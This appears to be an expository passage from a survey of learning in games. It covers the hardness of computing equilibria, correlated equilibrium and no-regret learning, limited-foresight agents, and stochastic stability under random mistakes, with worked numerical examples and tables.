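In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out two limits of the theorem on exact equilibria, which two of them had worked on. First, the game it uses is degenerate, meaning that its loop of equilibria depends on exact coincidences among the payoffs, which almost all games lack. Second, the theorem applies only to rules that treat every equilibrium on the loop alike. This excludes a rule that picks one equilibrium and heads straight for it, which converges in every game.

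Heading straight for an equilibrium is hardly learning, though, because the players have to compute the equilibrium before taking the first step. Biggar and colleagues therefore conjecture that the real obstacle is computational. Computing a Nash equilibrium belongs to PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution, though finding it may mean following an enormously long chain of steps. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, took this difficulty as evidence that convergence takes prohibitively long in some games. Under the conjecture, if a rule reached equilibrium in every game and each of its steps was quick to compute, every problem in PPAD would have a fast algorithm, which most computer scientists doubt. The conjecture applies even to rules that take exponentially many steps.

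Biggar and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, two families of convergent rules have steps that are too hard to compute. They also showed that a common style of proof is unlikely to settle the general conjecture, which remains open.

### How much of the hardness survives the 2026 algorithms

Many results about hard problems relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving the logic problem 3SAT takes time exponential in its number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. The refutation does not affect the theorems on fictitious play, uncoupled rules and the loop of equilibria, which assume nothing about computation, or the work of Biggar and colleagues, which relies on other assumptions.

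Aviad Rubinstein (2017) reports in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* that, for some fixed level of error, finding an approximate equilibrium in an n × n two-player game takes about n^(log n) steps, which matches the best known algorithm. For n = 1,000, that is around 10^30 steps. His proof assumes a separate hypothesis, the "Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD", which concerns the standard chain-following problem in PPAD.

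The new algorithms come close to refuting this hypothesis too, because the chain-following problem can be rewritten as a 3SAT problem of proportional size. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the algorithms take 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) steps, which reduces the exponent by less than a factor of log n compared with 2^n. The hypothesis for PPAD and the lower bound that depends on it survive only because the hypothesis ignores logarithmic factors in the exponent.

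The bound for finding an approximate equilibrium with close to the highest possible total payoff did depend on the refuted hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues show that many such bounds still hold in slightly weaker form under the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict. Their method would weaken this lower bound from n^(log n) to n^((log n)^(1−ε)) for any small positive ε, which would still rule out a polynomial-time algorithm.

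Equilibria are easier to compute in large populations if the modeller accepts enough error. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) studies n-player games in which only the number of people choosing each action matters. An error of 1/√n is achievable in polynomial time, but with three actions an error of 1/n is not, if the hypothesis for PPAD is true.

Requiring less of each player's choice doesn't necessarily make the problem easier. In *The computational intractability of not worst-responding* (2026), Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues require only that no player choose the worst available response, and show that the problem is still as intractable as Nash equilibrium when players can't randomize. All these results concern the hardest games of each type, so a particular game may still be easy to solve.

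### Correlated equilibrium and regret

Learners do much better if the modeller allows their choices to be correlated. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player which action to take, and neither player can gain by disobeying. A traffic light is such a mediator for two drivers at a crossing.

In Shapley's game, suppose the mediator picks one of the six pairs in the cycle at random. If Row hears "1", Column is equally likely to have heard 1 or 2. Row then expects 1/2 from action 1, 1/2 from action 2 and nothing from action 3, so it can't gain by disobeying. The same is true of Column. Each player earns 1/2 on average, compared with 1/3 at the Nash equilibrium.

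Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition than correlated equilibrium, because players must decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing its advice, and their only alternative is to play one fixed action throughout. If two players use fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors and start alike, they always choose the same action and tie in every round. Any fixed action would also average zero, because the other player uses each action equally often in the long run, so their long-run pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play Rock knows that the other will also play Rock and would do better by playing Paper.

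If the mediator's distribution is the record of past play, a player's average regret for an action is the average amount the player would have gained by ignoring the mediator and always playing that action. If every player uses a no-regret rule, these gains shrink to zero or below, and the record approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Agents with a restricted list of actions measure regret only against that list, so their record approaches the coarse correlated equilibria of the restricted game.

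To reach correlated equilibrium itself, players need to remove internal regret, which is the gain they would have made by replacing one action with another every time they played it. Talebi's version of regret matching does this, and in every finite game the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. The rule is uncoupled, but it is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the players' shared history provides coordination that Nash equilibrium excludes. Hart and Mas-Colell half-jokingly propose a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which some coordination must appear either in the equilibrium or in the learning. Finding a correlated equilibrium also takes much less communication than finding a Nash equilibrium. Babichenko and Rubinstein note that, with n players and a fixed number of actions each, the communication required grows only as a power of n.

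Fictitious play does not guarantee low regret. Ann and Bob earn nothing in the corridor, though either would have earned about 1/2 a round by always keeping left. In two-player zero-sum games, the gap is the sum of the two players' average regrets, so any pair of no-regret rules brings the frequencies to Nash equilibrium. With a suitable learning rate, multiplicative weights guarantees that the gap shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/2) in every such game, including the 20-action game in which the gap under fictitious play shrinks only as t^(−1/4). Shifting gradually between actions therefore avoids the slowdown.

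These guarantees apply to the whole record and give little information about what the agents are doing at any given time. Milionis and colleagues cite no-regret rules whose play diverges, cycles or is chaotic from one round to the next while the averages converge. Talebi simulated regret matching in matching pennies and found that frequencies over windows of 200 rounds remained unstable. Convergence of the long-run average is therefore of limited use in a model meant to predict next week's prices.

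### Agents who learn a simplified model of their environment

An agent may also learn only how a signal, such as a price, tends to behave, without seeing the other players. Hamed, Marden and Shamma (2026) study such agents in *Learning Empirical Evidence Equilibria under Weak Environmental Coupling*. Each agent keeps a limited memory, such as the last signal it saw, and records how often each signal follows what it remembers. It then plans as if these frequencies were fixed. In an empirical evidence equilibrium, every agent's plan is the best one given the frequencies it has recorded, and those frequencies match the ones that the agents' plans produce.

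In Piccione and Rubinstein's pricing model, a buyer who remembers only three prices sees no pattern in them. More experience won't correct this mistake, because nothing the buyer can record contradicts its view of prices. Learners like this can settle permanently on behaviour that a fully rational player would abandon.

Hamed and colleagues prove that agents can reach such an equilibrium by learning if their actions affect the environment only weakly. The agents choose the best actions under their current estimates, observe the resulting long-run frequencies, revise their estimates and repeat. Learning would be straightforward if their actions had no effect on the environment, because the frequencies would never change. When the effect is strong, each new plan changes the frequencies it was based on, and the process may never settle.

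The theorem assumes that an equilibrium exists and that each agent's best action in it is better than the alternatives by a clear margin. If agents are more likely to choose better actions but don't always choose the best one, the result no longer needs those assumptions, but the agents reach only an approximate equilibrium. Both versions assume that agents observe each plan long enough to learn its exact frequencies before changing it, which real agents can rarely do.

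Convergence is harder to guarantee when agents look further ahead. An error in an agent's model affects its estimate of every future round, and Hamed and colleagues' upper bound on the total error is proportional to 1/(1 − δ)², where δ is the weight the agent gives to each round relative to the one before. Raising δ from 0.7 to 0.9 makes that bound nine times larger. The proof therefore requires a weaker link between actions and environment for patient agents than for nearly myopic ones.

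## Deciding how far ahead agents look

Most of the learning rules described so far are myopic. A modeller who wants agents to look further ahead has to decide how many rounds they consider, what they expect themselves to do in those rounds, and how they value the position they will be in afterwards. The last choice often affects the result more than the number of rounds does.

### When myopia is a reasonable assumption

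Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob gave two reasons for assuming myopia in their 1993 model of how a population settles on a convention. First, only a few agents change strategy at a time, so today's best choice will likely stay good for a while. Second, many agents imitate whoever is doing well, and imitators do not work out the long-run effects of what they copy.

The first reason can make myopia fully rational. In the coordination game, s1 is the better choice when more than a third of the population uses it. Suppose 30% use it now and the share rises by one percentage point a round. A myopic agent chooses s2. A forward-looking agent that has to keep its choice for seven rounds also chooses s2, because s1's average share over those rounds is 33%. Over eight rounds, the average is 33.5% and s1 is better. If the share rose by only a tenth of a point a round, the myopic choice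 would still be best for agents that keep their choices for up to 67 rounds.

But this argument works only if the agent's choice does not affect what the others do. One agent in a large population has almost no such effect, but in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent who copies the agent's last move responds in the next round. This is why the myopic agent in the earlier example earned 13 points when it could have earned 31. The second reason covers more situations, but it describes how imitators behave and does not show that they choose well.

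### Looking a fixed number of rounds ahead

The simplest alternative to myopia is rolling look-ahead. The agent plans the best sequence of actions for the rounds it can see, takes the first action, and makes a new plan in the next round.

Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against grim trigger, which answers any defection by defecting forever. The agent sees n rounds, including the current one, and does not discount later payoffs. If n is 1, it defects, because defecting earns 4 and cooperating earns 3. If n is at least 2, defecting now earns 4 and then 1 in each of the other visible rounds, for a total of n + 3. The best alternative is to cooperate until the last visible round and then defect, which earns 3(n − 1) + 4 = 3n + 1. This total is larger, so the agent cooperates. In the next round it again sees n rounds, so it cooperates again and keeps postponing the defection without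 ever carrying it out.

If the game has ten rounds, an agent that sees two rounds cooperates nine times and defects in the tenth, when only one round is left. It earns 31, as much as the fully rational player, so seeing further would not increase its payoff. Cooperation arises differently in Neyman's model, where the players know when the game ends but their machines have no spare states for counting the rounds.

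The horizon must be long enough to include the punishment. If the opponent starts punishing only five rounds after a defection, an agent that sees five rounds notices no penalty and defects.

A longer horizon also gives a learning agent more reason to experiment. Suppose a Bayesian agent with a horizon of n rounds believes that its opponent plays grim trigger with probability q and otherwise always defects. By cooperating in the first round, the agent loses one point if the opponent always defects and gains 2n − 2 points if the opponent plays grim trigger. It therefore cooperates when q is above 1/(2n − 1), which is 1/3 for a horizon of two rounds and 1/19 for ten. A myopic Bayesian agent never cooperates, so it never observes the payoff from mutual cooperation.

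### Forecasting one's own behaviour

We might expect an agent to notice if it keeps making plans it doesn't carry out. In 1995 the economist Philippe Jehiel introduced an alternative, the limited forecast equilibrium, in which agents correctly predict their own and others' behaviour. In the version in *Learning to Play Limited Forecast Equilibria* (Jehiel 1998), two players take turns to move. For each action available now, a player forecasts the next few moves by both players, then takes the action with the highest discounted average payoff over that horizon. In equilibrium every forecast is correct, including forecasts about what would follow an action the player does not take. The horizon counts only future moves, so a horizon of zero is myopia and an infinite horizon is full rationality. An equilibrium always exists, and its forecasts repeat in a cycle.

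Correct forecasts make no difference in the grim-trigger example. An agent that sees two rounds and expects to cooperate in both compares 6 with 5, and cooperates. But suppose defecting against a cooperator paid 5.5 instead of 4. An agent using rolling look-ahead would still cooperate forever, because it compares 3 + 5.5 = 8.5 with 5.5 + 1 = 6.5. An agent that knows what it will do next faces a problem:

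- If it will cooperate in the next round, cooperating now earns 6 and defecting earns 6.5, so it defects now.
- If it will defect in the next round, cooperating now earns 8.5, so it cooperates now.

The agent's forecasts can be correct only if they alternate, for example with cooperation in odd rounds and defection in even ones. It then cooperates once, defects in round two, and earns 1 a round from then on, while the agent with the mistaken plan earns 3 a round.

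*Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Learning* (Jehiel, 2003) gives an example with a single agent that sees only its current choice and the next one. The agent first chooses between Down, which yields 1 and ends the problem, and Up, which yields 0 and leads to a second choice. At the second choice, Up yields 2 and leads to a last choice between −1/2 and −1, while Down yields 0 and leads to a last choice between 2 and −1. With rolling look-ahead, the agent starts with Up because it plans to choose Up again and collect the 2. At the second choice it can see the losses that would follow, so it chooses Down instead and collects 2 at the end, the most it could have earned. An agent that correctly expects to choose Down at the second choice cannot see what comes after that when it makes its first choice. If it gives equal weight to 2 and −1, it values starting with Up at 1/2, so it chooses Down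 immediately and earns 1.

Jehiel argues for correct forecasts on the grounds that players are unlikely to keep beliefs about their own behaviour that experience repeatedly contradicts. In his 1998 model, players begin with a finite set of possible forecasting rules and lose confidence in any rule that makes a wrong prediction. They also make occasional mistakes, and so learn what follows actions they would normally avoid. As mistakes become very rare, play settles on a limited forecast equilibrium.

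This makes limited forecasts more suitable for experienced agents and rolling look-ahead more suitable for agents in a new situation. But limited forecasts are a little strange even for experienced agents, because an agent that has faced Jehiel's problem often enough to know its own second choice has probably also noticed that Up leads to a payoff of 2.

In *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation*, Jehiel (2001) applied the idea to the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. He found that limited foresight can lead to permanent cooperation and that permanent defection cannot occur. Cooperation is possible because agents see far enough ahead to know that defecting would leave them worse off, but they never see a last round from which to reason backwards.

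The other half of the result is more surprising, because permanent defection is an equilibrium for fully rational players. A short horizon alone does not rule it out either, since two agents who each expect the other to defect whatever they do will both defect, and both will be right. The result must therefore depend on other features of Jehiel's model, in which a player's assessment of future payoffs varies with a random state of mind.

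### When players don't know each other's foresight

Both of Jehiel's players know what will happen within their horizons. Rampal's *Limited Foresight Equilibrium* (2022) studies finite games in which each player may see only some of the remaining stages and is unsure how many the opponent can see. To apply the idea, a modeller needs a rule for valuing moves whose consequences the player can't see. One rule Rampal uses is the midpoint between the lowest and highest payoffs the player could still receive.

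In the short centipede game described earlier, stopping pays 10 and 0 at the first move, 9 and 100 at the second, and 1,000 and 99 at the third, while never stopping pays 999 and 10,000. With the midpoint rule, the players reason as follows:

| Player | What the player sees | Value of stopping | Value of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, at the start | Own move only | 10 | (9 + 1,000)/2 = 504.5 |
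| Second | Own move only | 100 | (99 + 10,000)/2 = 5,049.5 |
| Second | Own move and the first player's last move | 100 | 99 |

The second player therefore stops if they see one move further and continues otherwise. This gives the first player reason to doubt that the second will stop, and even a slight doubt makes a fully far-sighted first player continue.

In longer games, players also learn about each other during play. Someone who passes up a chance to stop may be short-sighted, or may want to look short-sighted so that the opponent keeps going. In an earlier version of Rampal's theory, far-sighted players take this effect on their reputation into account.

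The model can explain why people in experiments continue in the centipede game for longer than backward induction predicts, but there are other possible explanations. A player may continue out of generosity, or because they expect the opponent to be generous. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij found in 2009 that people played differently against students than against chess experts, and concluded that players were responding to how rational they thought their opponents were. Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff questioned in 2011 whether the centipede game shows anything about backward induction. They found little correlation between how people played it and how they played games in which only one person could win.

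In *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, Rampal (2020) avoided the problem by using a game that leaves no room for cooperation. Two players take turns removing one, two or three items from a box of nine, and whoever removes the last item loses. The second player can always win by removing four minus the number the first player just took. Over all rounds, players in a winning position made a mistake 8% to 12% of the time with six to eight items left, but less than 2% of the time with two to four left. Agents with a short horizon would show this pattern, because they play well once they can see the end of the game.

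Experienced players also took advantage of the mistakes. A win paid 500 to the first player or 200 to the second, and a loss paid 50. The first player could win only if the second made a mistake, so moving first was worthwhile for a risk-neutral player only if the chance of a mistake was above one third. Players who had practised for twelve rounds chose to move first significantly more often when they knew their opponent was new to the game. In a second experiment, experienced players chose to move first significantly more often after seeing their opponent lose a similar game to a computer.

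The main rival explanation is level-k reasoning, which Ho and Su (2013) adapted to games with several stages in *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Sequential Games*. A level-1 player best responds to a simple rule, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on. Players differ in what they expect of others but all look equally far ahead, so the model has trouble explaining why mistakes become rarer towards the end. Limited foresight fitted Rampal's data better than level-k reasoning in both experiments. However, in the first experiment, its advantage over a model in which players make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more was only marginally significant.

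In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) recorded which information people looked up while bargaining over several rounds, and found that they looked a little way ahead instead of working back from the end. People made only slightly lower offers to robots than to other people, so fairness could not explain the results. They quickly learned backward induction when taught it. In *Limited backward induction*, Mantovani likewise found that most players of another counting game reasoned only about nearby moves.

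People's foresight remains limited even when the stakes are high. In *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2022) studied more than 40 years of the American television show *The Price Is Right* and found that contestants systematically departed from the backward-induction solution. A model with limited foresight explained their choices well.

### Why short-sighted agents can survive

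If looking further ahead were always an advantage, limited foresight would be hard to defend in a model where successful strategies spread. But an agent's foresight also changes how others treat it. Jehiel gives an example in which two players take turns to move, and each round's payoffs depend on the latest move of each:

| | Player 2's latest move is L | Player 2's latest move is R |
|---|---|---|
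| Player 1's latest move is U | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1's latest move is D | 3, 5 | 1, 6 |

Player 2 looks one move beyond its own. If player 1 is myopic, it answers R with U, which earns it 2 rather than 1. Playing R against D therefore earns player 2 only 6 + 2 = 8 over two rounds, compared with 5 + 5 = 10 from L. So player 2 always plays L, and player 1 averages 3.

If player 1 has perfect foresight, it knows that player 2 will return to L after R whatever player 1 does. Answering R with U would earn player 1 2 and then 1, while staying with D would earn it 1 and then 3, so it stays with D. Player 2 can then play R every other time without being punished, and player 1's average falls to 2. Player 1 does better when it is short-sighted enough to answer R with U.

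*Three steps ahead* (Heller, 2015) shows that a similar effect can keep short-sighted agents in a population even if foresight carries no direct payoff penalty. The agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma of uncertain length. An agent with a foresight of k learns the game's length when k rounds are left. With probability p, an agent also observes its opponent's foresight. If p is not too close to 0 or 1, there is a stable population in which some agents look one step ahead and the rest look three.

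The range of p for which this works widens as cooperation becomes more valuable. So suppose mutual cooperation pays 5 and defecting against a cooperator pays 6, with the other payoffs still 0 and 1, and that p is one half. Before they know when the game will end, all agents play win-stay lose-shift and cooperate. One-step lookers defect only in the last round. Three-step lookers defect in the last two, and also in the round before if they recognise another three-step looker. The total payoffs over the last three rounds are:

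| Agent | Against a one-step looker | Against a three-step looker | Average if half the population is of each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step looker | 11 | 6 | 8.5 |
| Two-step looker | 12 | 4.5 | 8.25 |
| Three-step looker | 12 | 5 | 8.5 |

The one-step looker loses a point against its own type by cooperating too long. It makes up for this against three-step lookers, who have no reason to defect early against an opponent they know won't defect until the end. If one-step lookers grew to 60% of the population, they would average 9.0 and three-step lookers 9.2, which would move the population back towards an even split. A newcomer who looked two steps ahead would earn less than either type.

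Agents that look one step ahead would gain too little from being recognised if agents almost never observed each other's foresight, and agents would compete to defect earlier and earlier if they almost always observed it. Heller also proves that when the payoff from mutual cooperation is above 3, this is essentially the only stable outcome in which agents cooperate while the end is still far off. Many outcomes without this early cooperation are also stable.

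The only limit on Heller's agents is when they learn about the end of the game. They can remember everything and use strategies of any complexity. His result therefore explains why agents might ignore a distant ending, but not why they would overlook the consequences of their own actions a few rounds later.

### Foresight in large populations

In a large economy, agents don't need to predict how a particular opponent will react, but prices depend on what everyone does. In *Bounded Foresight Equilibrium in Large Dynamic Economies with Heterogeneous Agents and Aggregate Shocks* (Islah and Light, 2025), agents correctly forecast variables such as the interest rate for the next N periods and assume these variables stay constant after that. Within those N periods, the forecasts must match what the agents' plans would produce. Agents make new plans as this N-period window moves forward, so they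 may not follow their earlier ones.

Islah and Light simulated a standard economy that switches between expansion and recession, in which households' total savings determine the interest rate. The standard deviation of the capital stock rose from 0.265 when households looked no periods ahead to 0.324 when they looked one ahead and 0.377 when they looked two ahead, and was 0.483 in a standard approximation of full foresight. Households that expect interest rates to change adjust their savings, which makes the economy more volatile.

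This extra volatility also makes the future harder to predict, so households' forecast errors grow at first as their horizon lengthens. The errors must eventually shrink, because agents with full foresight predict correctly. A modeller therefore can't judge how far ahead agents look from their forecast accuracy alone.

*Bounded Rationality Equilibrium Learning in Mean Field Games* (Eich, Fabian and colleagues, 2025) applies rolling look-ahead to mean field games, in which so many similar agents interact that each responds only to how the whole population is distributed. Each period, the agents find an equilibrium of a game covering only the next few periods and take the first action it prescribes. In one randomly generated game, where the agents' choices were also somewhat noisy, shorter horizons led to behaviour further from the full-horizon equilibrium.

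Both models limit foresight, but they treat the time beyond the agents' horizon differently. Islah and Light's households still care about the distant future but have a crude picture of it, while agents in the model of Eich and colleagues count only the rewards within their horizon. Some of the difference that Eich and colleagues find between short and long horizons may come from the assumption that later rewards have no value.

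### Valuing the position at the horizon

Modellers commonly give no value to what lies beyond an agent's horizon, often because they never considered the question. This can produce behaviour that has little to do with limited foresight. Suppose a household earns no interest, prefers to spend the same amount every period, and can see ten periods. If it puts no value on savings left at the end, it plans to spend a tenth of its wealth now. In the next period it again sees ten periods and spends a tenth of what remains. After ten periods it has 35% of its wealth left, whereas a fully rational household with 50 periods to live would have 80%. The short-sighted household overspends because it treats money as worthless beyond its ten-period horizon, an assumption that even people who never plan that far ahead are unlikely to hold.

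At the other extreme, an accurate value at the horizon can make foresight unnecessary. Suppose an agent faces grim trigger in a game with no last round, and discounts each round by 10% relative to the previous one. It sees only the current round but knows what each position is worth. Cooperating earns 3 now and leaves future rounds worth 27, while defecting earns 4 now and leaves future rounds worth 9, so the agent cooperates, as a fully rational agent would. With a one-round horizon, the choice between cooperation and defection depends on the value assigned to the end of that round.

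Board-game programs have long relied on such values. As Jehiel describes, Claude Shannon proposed in 1950 that a chess program search a few moves ahead and then score the resulting positions. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program scored positions by features such as how many more pieces a player had than the opponent. Programmers can adjust the weight of each feature using records of which positions led to wins. These programs are designed on the assumption that the opponent will choose the move that is worst for the program by the same scores. This assumption makes sense only in zero-sum games, so in other games a modeller also has to specify how each agent thinks the others value their positions.

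Economists have borrowed this design. *Monetary Policy Analysis when Planning Horizons are Finite* models people who plan a limited distance ahead and learn from experience how to value the situations they might reach. The model's predictions are close to those of full rationality under some conditions and very different under others.

Learned values become inaccurate when circumstances change, because they reflect the old circumstances. If an agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the truth each period, 35% of the original error remains after ten periods. Na and Xie (2023) find that limited planning combined with this kind of learning produces persistent errors in exchange rate forecasts, and that short-term and long-term expectations behave differently.

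*Boundedly rational backward induction* (Ke, 2019) takes a more general approach, setting out simple axioms for an agent that looks ahead perfectly for a fixed number of stages and then combines the possible later values into a single number. The midpoint rule in Rampal's experiments satisfies these axioms, though one of them only in a weak form. Many other rules satisfy them too, so a modeller can't tell from the axioms which one real people use.

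Errors in the values can even make a longer search worse. Suppose every position at the horizon is really worth 0, but the agent's estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If a move leads to one such position, its estimated value is correct on average. If it lets the agent choose among four, the agent takes the highest estimate, which is 1 unless all four are too low. The move then appears to be worth 0.875 on average, and the agent may prefer it to one that is certain to be worth 0.5. Each further round of choices gives the agent more chances to pick an overestimate. Computer scientists discovered around 1980 that searching deeper could lead to worse decisions in some games, and Jehiel notes that this typically happens when positions further ahead are not much easier to evaluate than nearer ones.

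A modeller who reports the effect of a longer horizon should therefore also vary the values assigned at its end. In the savings example, lengthening the household's horizon from ten periods to twenty reduces its first-period spending from 10% of its wealth to 5%. Keeping the ten-period horizon but valuing the remaining savings as if they had to last another ten periods has exactly the same effect, so a modeller could not tell from spending data alone which of the two had changed.

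## Adding random mistakes to find the long-run outcome

When a game has several equilibria, the one that myopic learners reach depends on their history, so a modeller who doesn't know the starting point can't predict the outcome. In the early 1990s, game theorists found that they could predict the long-run outcome by letting agents make occasional mistakes, which means the population can leave any equilibrium. When there are two equilibria and mistakes are rare enough, the population spends nearly all its time at the one that is harder to upset.

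### Ten students and two computers

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) explain the idea with ten students who each use one of two computers, s1 or s2, with the payoffs of the coordination game. In a simple version, every student each period picks the computer that is better given what all ten used in the last period, which is s1 if at least four used it and s2 otherwise. Each student then has a small probability ε of ending up with the other computer. This could be an error, an experiment, or the choice of a newcomer who doesn't know what the others use.

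If everyone uses s2, four mistakes in one period are enough to move everyone to s1, while three have no lasting effect. Moving everyone from s1 to s2 takes seven mistakes, because at most three users of s1 can remain. There are 210 ways to choose four students out of ten and 120 ways to choose seven. For small ε, the probability of leaving s2 in any period is therefore about 210ε⁴, and the probability of leaving s1 is about 120ε⁷. Leaving s1 is about 0.57ε³ times as likely as leaving s2, so halving the mistake rate ε makes this ratio about eight times smaller.

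| Mistake rate | Average wait to leave s2 (periods) | Average wait to leave s1 (periods) | Share of time at s1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78 | 110,000 | 99.93% |
| 5% | 970 | 12 million | 99.99% |
| 1% | 500,000 | 860 billion | 99.9999% |

An outcome is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there in the long run does not shrink to zero as mistakes become ever rarer. In this example, only s1 is stochastically stable, wherever the students start.

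### Risk dominance

The students end up with the computer that pays them more, but in other games rare mistakes lead to the worse equilibrium. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, use a game in which each player earns the following (the names of the actions are added here):

| | Other chooses High | Other chooses Safe |
|---|---|---|
| You choose High | 8 | 0 |
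| You choose Safe | 4 | 6 |

Everyone would be best off if all chose High, but High is the better choice for a player only when more than 60% of the others choose it. In a population of 100, about 40 mistakes are enough to move the population from High to Safe, while moving it back takes about 60. If all players make mistakes at the same rate, the population therefore spends almost all its time at Safe, where players earn 6 instead of 8.

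Safe is the risk-dominant action, meaning it is the best response to an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action. Against such an opponent, Safe earns 5 on average and High earns 4. In the students' game, s1 is both risk-dominant and better for everyone. Kandori, Mailath and Rob showed that when all members of a large population meet each other and choose best responses, apart from mistakes made at a constant rate, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the stochastically stable one.

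### Counting mistakes when agents sample the past

Young reached the same conclusion in 1993 for adaptive players, who best respond to a random sample of recent rounds. Suppose the record holds the last 30 rounds of the coordination game, all of them s2, and each player samples ten. If column players mistakenly choose s1 four times in quick succession, a row player whose sample includes all four will best respond with s1. If enough row players draw such samples, they fill the record with s1, and column players then have reason to choose it too. Moving play away from s1 takes seven mistakes. These are the same numbers of mistakes as for the students, but here the mistakes can happen in different rounds, as long as later players can sample them together.

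Young's method also works for games with more than two equilibria. The modeller first finds the fewest mistakes needed to pass from each equilibrium to each of the others. For three equilibria, these might be:

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 5 |
| B | 4 | – | 3 |
| C | 4 | 6 | – |

For each equilibrium, the modeller then finds the set of steps that leads there from all the others with the fewest mistakes. For C, the steps are A to B and B to C, which take 2 + 3 = 5 mistakes. The lowest total is 6 for B (from C to A, then to B) and 7 for A (from B to C, then to A). C has the lowest total of the three, so it is stochastically stable.

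The population can get from A to C in two stages. Two simultaneous mistakes take it to B, where it stays until three more happen together. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) explains a theorem by Glenn Ellison that takes such stops into account. In this example, the theorem implies that the expected wait for C grows like 1/ε³, whereas waiting for five simultaneous mistakes would take a time of order 1/ε⁵. Ellison compares this to a mouse evolving into a bat, which happens much faster if a mouse with only a flap of skin can survive.

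### How the choice of mistakes can reverse the prediction

These results assume that mistakes are equally likely in every situation, which Bergin and Lipman questioned. If mistakes represent experiments, players who all choose High have little reason to make any, because they already earn the game's highest payoff. Players who all choose Safe might experiment in the hope of earning more.

Bergin and Lipman therefore let the mistake rate be ε when the population is closer to settling at Safe, and ε^α when it is closer to settling at High. In a population of 100, the probability of leaving High is of order ε^(40α), and the probability of leaving Safe is still of order ε^60. If α is 2, the exponents are 80 and 60, so High is harder to leave and becomes the stochastically stable outcome. In large populations, the prediction switches from Safe to High once α exceeds 3/2 (60/40).

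They also proved that for any long-run pattern of play that can persist without mistakes, some set of mistake rates, as small as the modeller likes, produces a pattern arbitrarily close to it. This includes patterns that divide the time between several equilibria in any proportion. Adding mistakes therefore narrows the prediction only if the modeller restricts how the mistake rate varies from one situation to another.

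But an exponent of 2 is a drastic change. If players at Safe make a mistake one time in 100, players at High make one only one time in 10,000. Bergin and Lipman note that the original prediction still holds if the rate at High is a fixed fraction of the rate at Safe, because the fraction stops mattering as ε approaches zero. At realistic rates, though, the fraction can matter a lot. With 100 players, a mistake rate of 1% at Safe and 0.1% at High makes the two about equally hard to leave, since 0.01^60 and 0.001^40 are both 10^−120. At 5% and 0.5%, High lasts longer. A modeller with a particular mistake rate in mind should therefore calculate the result for that rate.

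Leaving a useless action out of the model can also change the long-run outcome. Weidenholzer describes a result by Kim and Wong that adding an action nobody would deliberately choose can make any of the original equilibria the long-run outcome. Suppose ten players each play the High–Safe game against all nine others, and they also have a third action that loses its user 150 in every encounter. Anyone who meets its user loses 50 if they chose High and 100 if they chose Safe. If all ten are at Safe and one takes the third action by mistake, each of the others would earn −50 in total from High and 8 × 6 − 100 = −52 from Safe, so they switch to High. One mistake is now enough to move the players away from Safe, but not away from High.

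### Mistakes that depend on payoffs

One reply to Bergin and Lipman is to model the mistakes. Under the logit rule, an agent chooses an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more that action earns than the alternative and β measures how strongly the agent responds to payoffs. When everyone is at Safe, an agent who chooses High earns 6 less, so with β = 1 an agent does it about 0.25% of the time. When everyone is at High, an agent who chooses Safe earns 4 less, and does it about 1.8% of the time. Logit agents make more mistakes at High, the opposite of what Bergin and Lipman suggested, because the logit rule depends on how much a player loses by deviating rather than on how satisfied players are with their current payoffs.

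Under the logit rule, the difficulty of leaving an equilibrium depends on the total payoff lost through the mistakes required. In a population of 100, leaving High takes 40 mistakes. The first loses a payoff of 4 and the last loses almost nothing, so the average loss is 2 and the total is about 80. Leaving Safe takes 60 mistakes with an average loss of 3, for a total of about 180. Safe is therefore still the long-run outcome, and by a wider margin than with a constant mistake rate.

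In *How Noise Matters*, Blume (1994) found a general condition for such results. He studied rules in which the odds of choosing one action over another depend on the payoff difference. If a mistake that loses a given amount of payoff is equally likely whichever action is the wrong one, rare mistakes select the risk-dominant equilibrium in any two-action coordination game with a large enough population. Constant mistake rates and the logit rule both have this symmetry. For any rule of this type that lacks the symmetry, there is a game in which mistakes select the other equilibrium.

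*Building Stable Conventions* (Newton, 2018) builds on a condition from Peski (2010) that also covers agents who interact with only some of the others. Roughly, a switch from Safe to High must be at least as likely as the opposite switch would be if every player's action were reversed, or if even more players chose High than in that reversed case. Everyone choosing High is then stochastically stable. The same holds for Safe with the names exchanged. Newton proved that the whole population meets the condition if each agent's rule does, even if some agents best respond and others imitate, so a modeller can check one agent at a time.

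Ille's *The Dynamics of Norms and Conventions under Random Matching* lets both the mistake rate and the sample size in Young's model depend on the loss from a wrong choice. Young's prediction still holds if the payoffs have a certain symmetry, or if only the relative size of the loss matters.

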